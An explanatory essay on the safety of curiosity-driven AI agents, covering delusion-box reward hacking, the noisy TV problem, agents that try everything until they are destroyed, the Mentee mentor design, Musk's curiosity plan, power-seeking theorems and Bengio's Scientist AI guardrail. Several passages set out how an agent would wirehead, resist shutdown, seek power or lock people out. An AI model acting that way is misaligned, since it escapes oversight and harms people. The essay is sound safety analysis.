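Aslanides (2017) simulated a similar situation in *AIXIJS*, a thesis with software that runs small approximations of these agents in a web browser. A reward-seeking agent searched a grid for a reward dispenser. One tile would let the agent modify itself so that everything it saw carried the maximum reward. The agent searched normally until that tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then dropped the search, went straight to the tile, and did nothing useful afterwards.

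Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker gets a single reward when its observations match a goal, and the reward halves with every step it takes. If reaching the goal honestly takes five steps and faking the right observations takes one, faking is the better choice once P exceeds 2^(1−5), or 1/16. The prediction-seeker earns a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to replace its observations of the world with trivially predictable ones. This is why the safety case for purely predictive AI depends on giving the predictor no reward for consequences.

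The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses as it can by a fixed future time. The box can't help it do this, because once the agent knows how the box works, a faked observation only repeats what the agent wrote into the program and rules out nothing. While the agent watches fakes, it also misses observations that would have taught it something. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), Orseau gave the principle as "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he wasn't sure.

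The support for this is weaker than it sounds. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", to distinguish them from theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker concerns an unusual version that already knows the true world and picks the actions that would teach the most to an agent that did not. They expect the ordinary learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it may still experiment with it.

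Orseau's principle also relies on unlimited computation, which lets an ideal agent know in advance what any program it writes will output. A real machine can easily write a short program whose output it can't predict, such as one that factorises enormous numbers, and run it in the box. Depending on how the machine measures its own learning, it might collect reward this way indefinitely, learning some arithmetic but nothing about the world outside.

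A more practical difficulty is that Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has no reward signal. It looks ahead and compares futures by how much it would know in each. A developer who wanted a curious chatbot would more likely compute information gain with separate code and use the result as a reward. A system that learned to pursue that reward would be a reward-seeker, and the two-thirds calculation would apply to it. Ring and Orseau argue for an agent that cares about knowing things, and rewarding a system for knowing things may or may not produce one.

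In the second half of the paper, the world can also rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. The reward-seeker can then get unlimited reward from the box as long as its program stays intact, and in a simplified case its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent that cares only about survival. The knowledge-seeker does not act only to survive, because staying alive is not enough to keep it learning. But it has to stay alive to learn, so it also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its program, and arguments about power-seeking start from that kind of reason.

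### Noise that looks like knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) presented the agent as fully autonomous, needing no teacher, and proved that it explores its world optimally in the long run. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the proof works only for deterministic worlds, in which the same actions always lead to the same observations. In a world with randomness, the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

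This is the noisy TV problem, and the 2011 agent has it because it maximises entropy, the average surprise it expects. In a deterministic world each hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome, so if the agent is unsure what it will see, that can only be because its hypotheses disagree, and seeing the outcome will refute some of them. Once hypotheses can include chance, uncertainty has two sources:

uncertainty about the next observation = expected information gain + average noise

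Noise here means the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in. An entropy-seeker maximises the left-hand side, regardless of how much each of the two terms contributes.

Suppose the agent can flip one of two coins. It knows that the silver coin is fair and that the gold coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. A flip of the silver coin has 1 bit of entropy, all of it noise. The gold coin will land heads with probability 3/4, so a flip has 0.81 bits of entropy. On average, 0.5 bits of that is noise (1 bit if the coin is fair, none if it has two heads), so the expected information gain is 0.31 bits. The entropy-seeker flips the silver coin because its entropy is higher, but learns nothing from it.

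Noise also brings back the problem of the delusion box. An entropy-seeker that could connect the box to a source of random numbers would never need to look at the world again. Orseau himself said one could count staring at the detuned screen as a kind of self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) repaired the agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by having it maximise only expected information gain. Sun and colleagues had analysed this quantity two years earlier, and the 2013 paper applied it to every world that a computer could simulate, including random ones. The new agent ignores the silver coin and flips the gold one. Orseau and colleagues prove that it doesn't treat noise as information, and that it comes to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. They also show that it avoids inescapable traps.

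Aslanides compared the old and new agents in a simulation called "Hooked on noise". Each agent explored a small grid in which one tile produced random observations and no reward. Two entropy-seeking agents, which scored improbability in slightly different ways, both settled on the noisy tile and stopped exploring. The information-seeker explored the grid normally. Researchers later found the same failure in neural networks trained to play games, where it is harder to fix because a neural network has no list of hypotheses from which to compute information gain.

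The simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because Aslanides gave the agents a model that already spelled out the possible worlds. But he found that the agents can behave differently even without a noisy tile. In another grid, the only unusual feature was a dispenser that worked three times in four. When the agents had to learn about each tile separately, the information-seeker and the entropy-seekers differed greatly in how much they explored. The information-seeker had visited every reachable tile well before step 200, but it kept exploring because finding nothing on one visit to a tile doesn't rule out a dispenser that sometimes fails.

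### Why an agent that tries everything is doomed

An agent that explores can have an accident it can't recover from. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and examines what happens to agents with the best long-run guarantees.

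The guarantee is asymptotic optimality, which means that in every world a computer could simulate, the agent's expected reward approaches the best that any agent could achieve from its current position. This is a modest demand in one way, since an agent at the bottom of a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible from there. A weaker version requires only that the agent's average shortfall over its lifetime shrink to zero.

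The same three researchers had recently built the first agent known to meet the strong version. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) called it Inq, for inquisitive, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq seeks reward, but it explores like the 2013 knowledge-seeker. It considers "expeditions" of every length, each a plan for gaining as much information as possible in that many steps. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next step. The information left to gain is finite, so Inq explores less and less often.

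The 2020 theorem needs one assumption about the true world, that no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this No Heaven. Under this assumption, they prove that for any event, an agent with the strong guarantee will either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach any recurring situation in which it could destroy itself.

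The proof turns on the fact that the guarantee covers very strange worlds. Suppose an agent has tried some risky manoeuvre nine times, with poor results. Now imagine a second world that matches the true one in every detail until the tenth attempt, and after that pays the maximum reward for ever. A computer could simulate such a world, so the guarantee has to hold there. If the agent gives up after nine attempts, it will have exactly the same experiences in both worlds. In the imagined world, though, perfect reward is always one attempt away and the agent is always declining it, so it never becomes optimal. An agent with the guarantee therefore can't give up after nine attempts, and the same reasoning rules out giving up after any other number. (No Heaven matters here because an agent already receiving near-perfect reward would lose almost nothing by declining.)

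Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It holds for plans of any finite length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent will keep trying each plan for as long as the situation recurs. If each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

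Notable agents that the theorem covers include Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampler. BayesExp explores in bursts whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. The Thompson sampler picks a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. These last two have only the weaker guarantee, so they may escape destruction if the opportunities for it become rare enough. All three agents try everything even where No Heaven fails. The LessWrong forum post *Computational complexity of RL with traps* likewise describes posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, as "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap given enough time".

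The proof counts an agent as "incapacitated" if it has lost access to its own destruction, which is a broader condition than the word suggests. An agent that had made itself indestructible would meet it without being crippled. Cohen and colleagues concede that, under some definitions of destruction, it could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that don't amount to incapacity. But they think the loss would normally be severe for an advanced agent in the real world, and compare it to a psychiatric hospital keeping pens away from patients.

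The theorem's generality is more worrying for people than the agent's own fate, because the event can be anything that would show up in the agent's observations, including the poisoning of a particular reservoir. If opportunities to poison it keep arising, an agent with the strong guarantee will eventually do so, unless it loses the ability first.

The theorem gives no date for the fatal attempt, so a system that a developer runs for a year may never reach it. It also concerns agents that must do well in every computable world. Commenting on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen's post about the paper, a reader objected that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he doesn't need to keep testing them. Cohen replied that the reader is only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force a choice between giving up knowledge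 and risking destruction.

I agree with the reader's objection as far as it goes, because no engineer would require an agent to succeed in worlds that turn into paradise on the tenth attempt.

The trade-off remains when the guarantee is weaker, because the agent still has to decide which risks are worth taking.

AIXI, for example, lacks the guarantee and can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or never gives any reward. The agent considers the two possibilities equally likely. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and it is then right never to try again.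 By not trying again, the agent may miss out on a large reward, but it would also survive if the action were deadly.

When another reader asked why developers shouldn't build agents like this, Cohen answered that the agent's behaviour would then depend entirely on its starting beliefs, because almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of them. An agent that begins 99% sure that every neighbouring square is a trap will stay where it is and never find out it was wrong.

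### What an agent must know to recognise a trap

Orseau and colleagues showed in 2013 that a knowledge-seeker avoids inescapable traps, while Cohen and colleagues showed in 2020 that agents which explore in the same way enter them. The results are compatible because the 2020 theorem concerns agents with a guarantee about reward, which a pure knowledge-seeker lacks. The 2013 result concerns what the agent expects, so it applies to traps the agent already believes in. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that the agent gives no value to jumping into a trap where its observations would be the same whatever it did.

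Suppose an agent is in a room with a closed door. It thinks the door is equally likely to lead to a second room, with 10 bits of information in it, or to a pit where nothing ever changes. By going through, the agent would gain 1 bit from finding out which is there and have a 50% chance of gaining 10 more, so the door is worth 6 bits in expectation. If the first room still contains 20 bits that the agent hasn't learned, a patient agent will collect those before it risks the pit. Once it has learned everything in the room, staying is worth nothing and the door is still worth 6 bits, so it goes through. The door would be worth about 0.18 bits even if the agent were 99% sure of the pit, and would be worth nothing only if it were certain of the pit.

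So a knowledge-seeker puts off dangerous experiments but doesn't refuse them. If it dies, it loses only the information it would otherwise have gained, and the more it has already learned, the less that is. The proof that the agent comes to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take supports the same conclusion. To have accurate beliefs about the door, the agent must learn what lies behind it, either by finding evidence elsewhere or by opening it.

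The agent has to get that evidence without falling into the pit, whether from its starting beliefs, from watching someone else fall, from a general law that covers pits it hasn't visited, or from a warning it has reason to trust. One of the three researchers who wrote the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. Most children get plenty of evidence about falling without jumping off a cliff, but an AI that explores new chemistry, or new ways to influence people, may have no such evidence about the worst outcomes.

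The 2013 sense of a trap also covers only situations where the agent stops learning, so a disaster that killed many people but left plenty to observe wouldn't count as one. These proofs give the agent no reason to avoid such a disaster unless it would learn more from the people if they lived.

### Mentee and its human mentor

Cohen concludes in his post that "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted party explore instead. The 2020 paper describes an agent called Mentee that works this way. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who chooses the action while Mentee watches.

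The difficult part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee keeps one set of beliefs about the world and another about how the mentor behaves, and estimates how much it would learn about both by deferring for m steps:

chance of deferring = Σ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, (η / m) × G(m, k))

The sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. Including estimates from earlier steps gives a long demonstration some chance of running to its end. The weights add up to 1. Single-step demonstrations get half the total, two-step demonstrations get a sixth and three-step demonstrations get a twelfth.

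Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, assuming that it doesn't become ever more far-sighted and that its hypotheses include correct models of the world and of the mentor's behavior. First, the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. Second, in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. It may earn more, which could not be expected of a pure imitator.

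They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. Reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start and gave 1 point three times in four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

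The test is favourable because the mentor could not make a fatal mistake. A human mentor would have to be someone who can be trusted to avoid whichever disaster matters most, and the paper suggests a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. It isn't clear who would qualify for an AI working beyond what any person understands.

Mentee uses human judgement differently from approval training. The mentor acts instead of scoring, so Mentee gains nothing by pleasing the mentor, although flattery could return if human ratings supplied its reward when the mentor is not in control. Cohen and colleagues also considered letting a person veto dangerous actions, which they prefer where the person can recognise the danger, because it interferes less. But a person may fail to see that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions is deadly and still never carry it out, because it is so unfamiliar, so handing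 over control can avoid dangers that a veto would miss.

The drawback is that people decide what is worth trying. Mentee uses information gain, the 2013 agent's whole goal, only to decide when to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child, whose parents try to keep the world safe enough to explore until the child can judge which risks to avoid: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Their guarantee covers only exploration. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly from what the mentor showed it and walk into a trap that the mentor never had occasion to avoid.

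## Would a curious AI seek power or spare humanity?

An agent that wants only knowledge might keep people alive, but only because it could learn more from them alive than dead. Elon Musk has based a safety plan on this reason. In July 2023, when xAI was new, he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

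### Musk's argument

Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that an AI has to exist in order to understand the universe, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread. It will want many kinds of mind ("scope") as well as many copies ("scale"). Humanity is part of the universe, and the AI can find out where humanity goes next only by letting it continue. In his view, eliminating people would free enough resources for only a very small number of extra robots, all alike, and would destroy the information associated with humanity.

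Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI that was unsure whether people had anything left to teach it could also keep them and decide later, but it could not reverse their extinction. This argument requires only that people be worth more to the AI than the little it would give up to keep them, even if they aren't the most interesting thing in the galaxy.

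Musk told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. He also doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He thinks human intelligence will eventually be less than 1% of the total, and that it would be foolish to assume people could control the rest. So his argument, if sound, is a reason to expect humanity to survive, but it leaves largely open who would make the decisions.

He prefers curiosity to a moral code mainly because somebody would have to choose whose morality to program. The blogger Scott Alexander shares this concern in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander finds it creepy to build one culture's values into an AI and worries that doing so could permanently end moral progress. He also calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole alignment strategy.

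### Being interesting to an AI

Alexander's main objection is that being curious about a creature doesn't mean treating it well. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It might also lose interest. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to questions such as how long a rat will struggle before it drowns.

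The formula for information gain supports him on both points. It has no term for what an observation does to the person observed, and each additional observation tends to add less information. Suppose the AI wants to know what share of people would act in a certain way and, as with the coin of unknown bias, starts with no idea of the answer. Testing 8,000 people would give it about 6 bits, and testing all 8 billion would give it about 16. Testing one person in a million would therefore provide more than a third of the information. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on.

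The best reply is that people, unlike a coin, keep inventing things, so an AI that wants to know what free people will do next has to leave some of them free. This is a better argument for freedom than Musk's comparison with rocks, but it doesn't settle how long the AI would leave people free, or how many, since one undisturbed island might be enough for it to study.

Patel raised a similar worry, pointing out that people are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. When Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans, Musk replied that he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. That instruction is a second goal, and he would hardly need it if curiosity were enough.

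An AI might also find something else more interesting than people. When Patel suggested this, Musk said that robots would be less interesting because they would be copies of one another. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that wanted variety wouldn't make its robots different. Alexander imagines an AI that studies human flourishing for a thousand years and then replaces humanity with sentient lizard-people. Musk could answer that a galaxy has room for both, which is fair while space is plentiful.

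The case that a curious AI would spare humanity is weaker while the AI has only Earth to work with. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, object that happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient way to produce truths. An AI that maximises its learning will compare keeping people with the best other use of the same land, energy and matter. Early on, those resources might be most of what it can reach.

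The answer also depends on what counts as unknown. If the unknowns are fixed laws of nature and of human behaviour, people are useful only as a source of data about those laws, and the AI will eventually have enough. If the unknowns include the current state of the world, people supply new information every day, as Musk wants. But a screen of random digits also supplies new information, without needing food or housing. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus" of this sort, something boring to everyone else that would fascinate the AI.

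Different goals could be called "understanding the universe", and some of the critics' examples apply to one kind but not another. Alexander describes an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and which destroys the solar system because it can be certain about empty space. Mowshowitz observes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI rewarded for certainty or accurate prediction could gain from simplifying the world in this way, so the complexity of people would be an obstacle to it. An AI rewarded for information gain about fixed facts could not gain this way, because it would have less left to learn from.

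### Whether developers could instil the goal

Even if curiosity were safe, Alexander doubts that developers could produce it. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by uncovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. It might still be curious only about things that already exist. Once powerful, it could forbid people to have children because more people would make the world more complicated.

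Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, and that training one to seek truth does not reliably make it care about truth. They cite Grok's antisemitic posts as an example, though these are weak evidence about the effects of a curiosity reward.

An intrinsic reward avoids part of this difficulty. In Alexander's example, a person decides which actions look curious and can make mistakes. A program can instead compute information gain from the AI's own beliefs, which removes those mistakes. But the AI may still learn to want something that was only correlated with information gain during training.

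Another reply is that modern models understand what people mean. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no, and gave the obvious moral reasons. A model with this much understanding seems unlikely to mistake curiosity for a wish to empty the solar system. But a model can understand a request without being motivated by it, and models that cheat on tests often understand what the user wanted.

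Alexander accepts that instilling a goal is no harder for Musk than for other developers, but he sees practical disadvantages in choosing curiosity. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office today, so developers can practise on weak versions before they build strong ones, whereas it is less clear what work a maximally curious AI would do. The owner of an obedient AI could also order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. An AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no particular reason to obey.

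### Why a curious AI might want a bigger laboratory

A curious AI might have a reason to keep people from stopping it. Suppose it has 100 days and a small laboratory that yields 1 bit of information a day. If it simply gets on with its work, it will learn 100 bits. If it spends the first 20 days building a larger laboratory that yields 5 bits a day, it will learn nothing in that time and then

80 days × 5 bits = 400 bits

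so building is four times as good, even though the reward has no term for laboratories. The AI needs some patience, because the larger laboratory pays off only if the AI has more than 25 days in all.

If someone switches the AI off on day 20, it loses all 400 bits. If it sees a 10% chance of this, its expected total falls to 360 bits, so removing the risk is worth 40 bits, or eight days of the larger laboratory's output. An AI that cared only about information would accept up to eight days' delay to make sure nobody could switch it off. It would have the same reason to stop anyone from taking the laboratory away.

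The incentive depends on how much there is to learn. If only 90 bits were available, the AI would collect them all within the 100 days using the small laboratory. A larger one would help only if the AI preferred to learn sooner. Once it had learned everything it could, it would lose nothing by being switched off. A curious AI may therefore have little use for more resources on a small, well-defined problem, but "understand the universe" is a vast and open-ended one.

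A curious AI that wants a laboratory also wouldn't necessarily steal one. If people will rent equipment to a well-behaved AI, cooperation may be the quickest way to learn. But this protects people only while the AI learns more by cooperating, because a reward for information gain doesn't count what others lose.

### Empowerment and the claim about curiosity

An agent rewarded for its own empowerment has a more direct motive to seek power, because gaining control itself increases the reward. This motive doesn't fade as the agent learns. The familiar four-position switch is still worth 2 bits to it, and a second, independent one raises the number of states it can bring about from 4 to 16 and its empowerment to 4 bits. When the agent is off, it can bring about only one result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

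Other people can lower the reward just by being unpredictable. Suppose the agent's only switch has four positions, and half the time someone turns it to a random one after the agent sets it but before the agent sees the result. The result then matches the agent's choice only five times in eight, and its empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45. The agent could recover the loss by locking the door to keep the person out, even if it didn't dislike them or have any plans for the switch.

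Hayashi and Takahashi extend this reasoning to curiosity. They argue that power-seeking also comes from the drive to reduce uncertainty, whereas many writers regard it as a means to some further reward. They warn that this applies even to an "AI scientist" that pursues truth out of pure curiosity. If they are right, a curious AI would want control for its own sake.

Their mathematics concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It maintains a weighted mixture of possible ways to behave, and the mixture gets closer to the best behaviour as the agent learns. Their central equation can be written as

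variational empowerment = empowerment − gap

where the gap is the KL divergence between the best behaviour and the agent's current mixture, added up over the steps ahead. "Variational" here means that the quantity on the left is an approximation. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the approximation rises to the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment.

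The equation doesn't establish that an agent will look for places with more options. Suppose an agent is in a room where its empowerment is 1 bit, and its behaviour falls 0.6 bits short of the best possible in that room. The approximation starts at 0.4 bits and rises to 1 bit as the agent learns to close that gap. If the room next door offers 4 bits, nothing in the equation makes the agent go there.

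The equations also take the probabilities of the agent's actions from its reward-maximising behaviour, whereas empowerment uses whichever mix of actions gives the highest mutual information. The two can differ greatly. If an agent always takes its single best action, there is no uncertainty about its choice for its observations to reduce, so the mutual information is zero, however many other options the agent had.

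The step to curiosity has even less support. Hayashi and Takahashi equate empowerment with curiosity-driven exploration in their text, but their equations contain no term for information gained about how the world works. The closest term is for prediction error, which the agent tries to reduce and can reduce by learning to predict whatever is in front of it, without looking for anything new. As the sealed box and the familiar switch showed, an agent can have either information gain or empowerment without the other.

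In one of Hayashi and Takahashi's examples, an agent chooses between a region that offers many actions and some knowledge and a region that offers less of both. A curious agent and an empowerment-seeker would probably both choose the first, so the example can't separate the two motives. The warning about AI scientists may still be sound. The laboratory example supports it better, but there the agent seeks control only as a means to knowledge, which is the older explanation that Hayashi and Takahashi set out to go beyond.

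### Theorems about most goals

The best-known mathematical result on power-seeking comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) and does not involve curiosity. The paper studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and always acts optimally. It defines the power of a state as the reward the agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the better of the two.

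They then ask which actions are best for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in either a library or a workshop. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways, and staying on is best in four of them. With 999 places to settle instead of two, and all the rewards different, staying on would be best in 999 of every 1,000 assignments.

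Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of options contains a copy of another, and the states connect in certain ways, then at least as many ways of assigning the same rewards to states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. It follows that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown for an agent that maximises its average reward over the very long run. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

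The result is not true by definition, because seeking power can be a detour. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the path to the state with more power (3/4 against 2/3) is best for only a third of random reward functions. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts perfectly, and they say it does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many imperfect decision-makers, requiring only that changing their settings can redirect their choices towards different outcomes.

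Counting reward functions doesn't show how an AI with one particular reward will behave. In the example with the library and the workshop, two of the six assignments make switching off the best choice, and a developer might have picked one of those. Information gain also doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well, because its reward isn't fixed to a state. For example, the sealed box is worth opening only the first time.

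An agent rewarded for information gain will prefer to stay on as long as it expects to learn anything more. Expected information gain is never negative, and an agent that is off gains nothing, so shutdown always has the lowest possible value. This follows directly from the reward and doesn't depend on what most goals favour.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the general claim. He considers agents with random goals, and treats power as the range of outcomes, or odds of outcomes, that an agent can choose. Survival and free information never narrow this range, and resources such as money usually widen it, so these agents will tend to want all three. But he proves that no complete ranking of situations by power predicts what they will choose.

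His proof uses two kinds of power that can't be compared without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the first option, because its chance of avoiding that outcome is 100% instead of 92%. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, because its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%.

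Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal, and less predictive when many strong parties keep one another in check. He also notes that power need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever another suggests, each has complete power over the toppings. He does not claim that developers choose goals at random.

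Thorstad is more sceptical. He says the usual argument for catastrophe needs AI systems to seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control, and having a reason to avoid shutdown is much weaker than that. He also tests the theorem by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. By the same reasoning, developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because Dreamland's states are so alike, then counting states is also a poor guide to how an AI would regard shutdown.

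Thorstad's Dreamland example works against the counting argument, but it doesn't apply to a curious AI. A curious AI would stay out of Dreamland because it would soon have nothing left to learn there and could never leave. An AI rewarded for surprise might choose to enter if the sheep there were random enough to keep surprising it.

He also objects that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her, and swapping those two values on paper doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber. Similarly, a capable AI with reasonably good training might be very unlikely to end up with most of the reward functions that Turner and colleagues count.

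Real agents also have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A chatbot that received a curiosity reward on top of its other training might keep such scruples. An AI driven only by curiosity would have none, and would decide whether to rob the bank based on how much it could learn with the money.

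## The safety case for an AI that predicts and does not act

Learning about the world can require acting on it, so a curious AI might do something harmful, such as robbing a bank. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed an AI that aims at the truth but has no drive to seek it out. He calls it Scientist AI, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says it could speed up scientific research, check what less trustworthy AI agents are about to do, and help people design smarter AI.

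Bengio thinks current chatbots acquire goals that nobody chose. Some come from imitating human writing, because people write to persuade or to get their way. Others come from approval training, which rewards an answer for its effect on the reader. Scientist AI is meant to remove both sources by changing the training data and what training rewards.

### Separating facts from claims

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but for which word comes next. If the internet filled with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, a model trained on it would learn to produce more of them.

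LawZero's remedy is to sort the text before training on it, which it calls contextualization. It treats measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts. It records everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, though it is true that he wrote it. In this form, many flat-Earth posts would teach the Predictor about the people who write them.

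The Predictor still has to judge whether the claims are true. When a record shows that someone wrote X, a second component, the Explainer, must list "X is true" as a possible explanation. The Predictor must give that explanation a probability. Training pushes these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what the rules of probability imply given some starting beliefs and the data.

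Suppose a new pill has a 10% chance of curing colds. Its maker announces that it works, which the maker would do 95% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it didn't. The announcement raises the probability only to 10.5%. A favourable result from an independent trial, which would occur 80% of the time if the pill worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, would instead raise it to 64%. A user's statement "I believe the pill works" is another record of what someone believes, and usually weak evidence that the pill works. Agreeing with the user also earns the Predictor no reward, so this training has no built-in incentive for sycophancy.

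### The guardrail

Some true answers are dangerous, so LawZero's design checks for harm before releasing a prediction. In its example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The surrounding code, called the Scaffold, then queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the user sees that answer and if the user doesn't. Releasing it carries a 30% chance of harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

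Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the difference in log-odds:

added risk = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and a negative result counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a threshold that the designers choose. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the toxin answer would add about 3.7.

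Log-odds are more sensitive to changes in small risks than in large ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 30% to 40%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.44. Designers might therefore also want to limit the increase in percentage points. The rule also relies on silence being safe, which it may not be if the user is asking about an overdose. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis.

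The Predictor has no preference about whether people live or die. LawZero acknowledges this and considers it an advantage, because a system with no preferences about the world has no incentive to distort its forecasts. People's safety depends on which harms the designers list for the guardrail and how accurately the Predictor forecasts them.

### Consequence-invariance

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous if it can make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and must also predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then lose on purpose.

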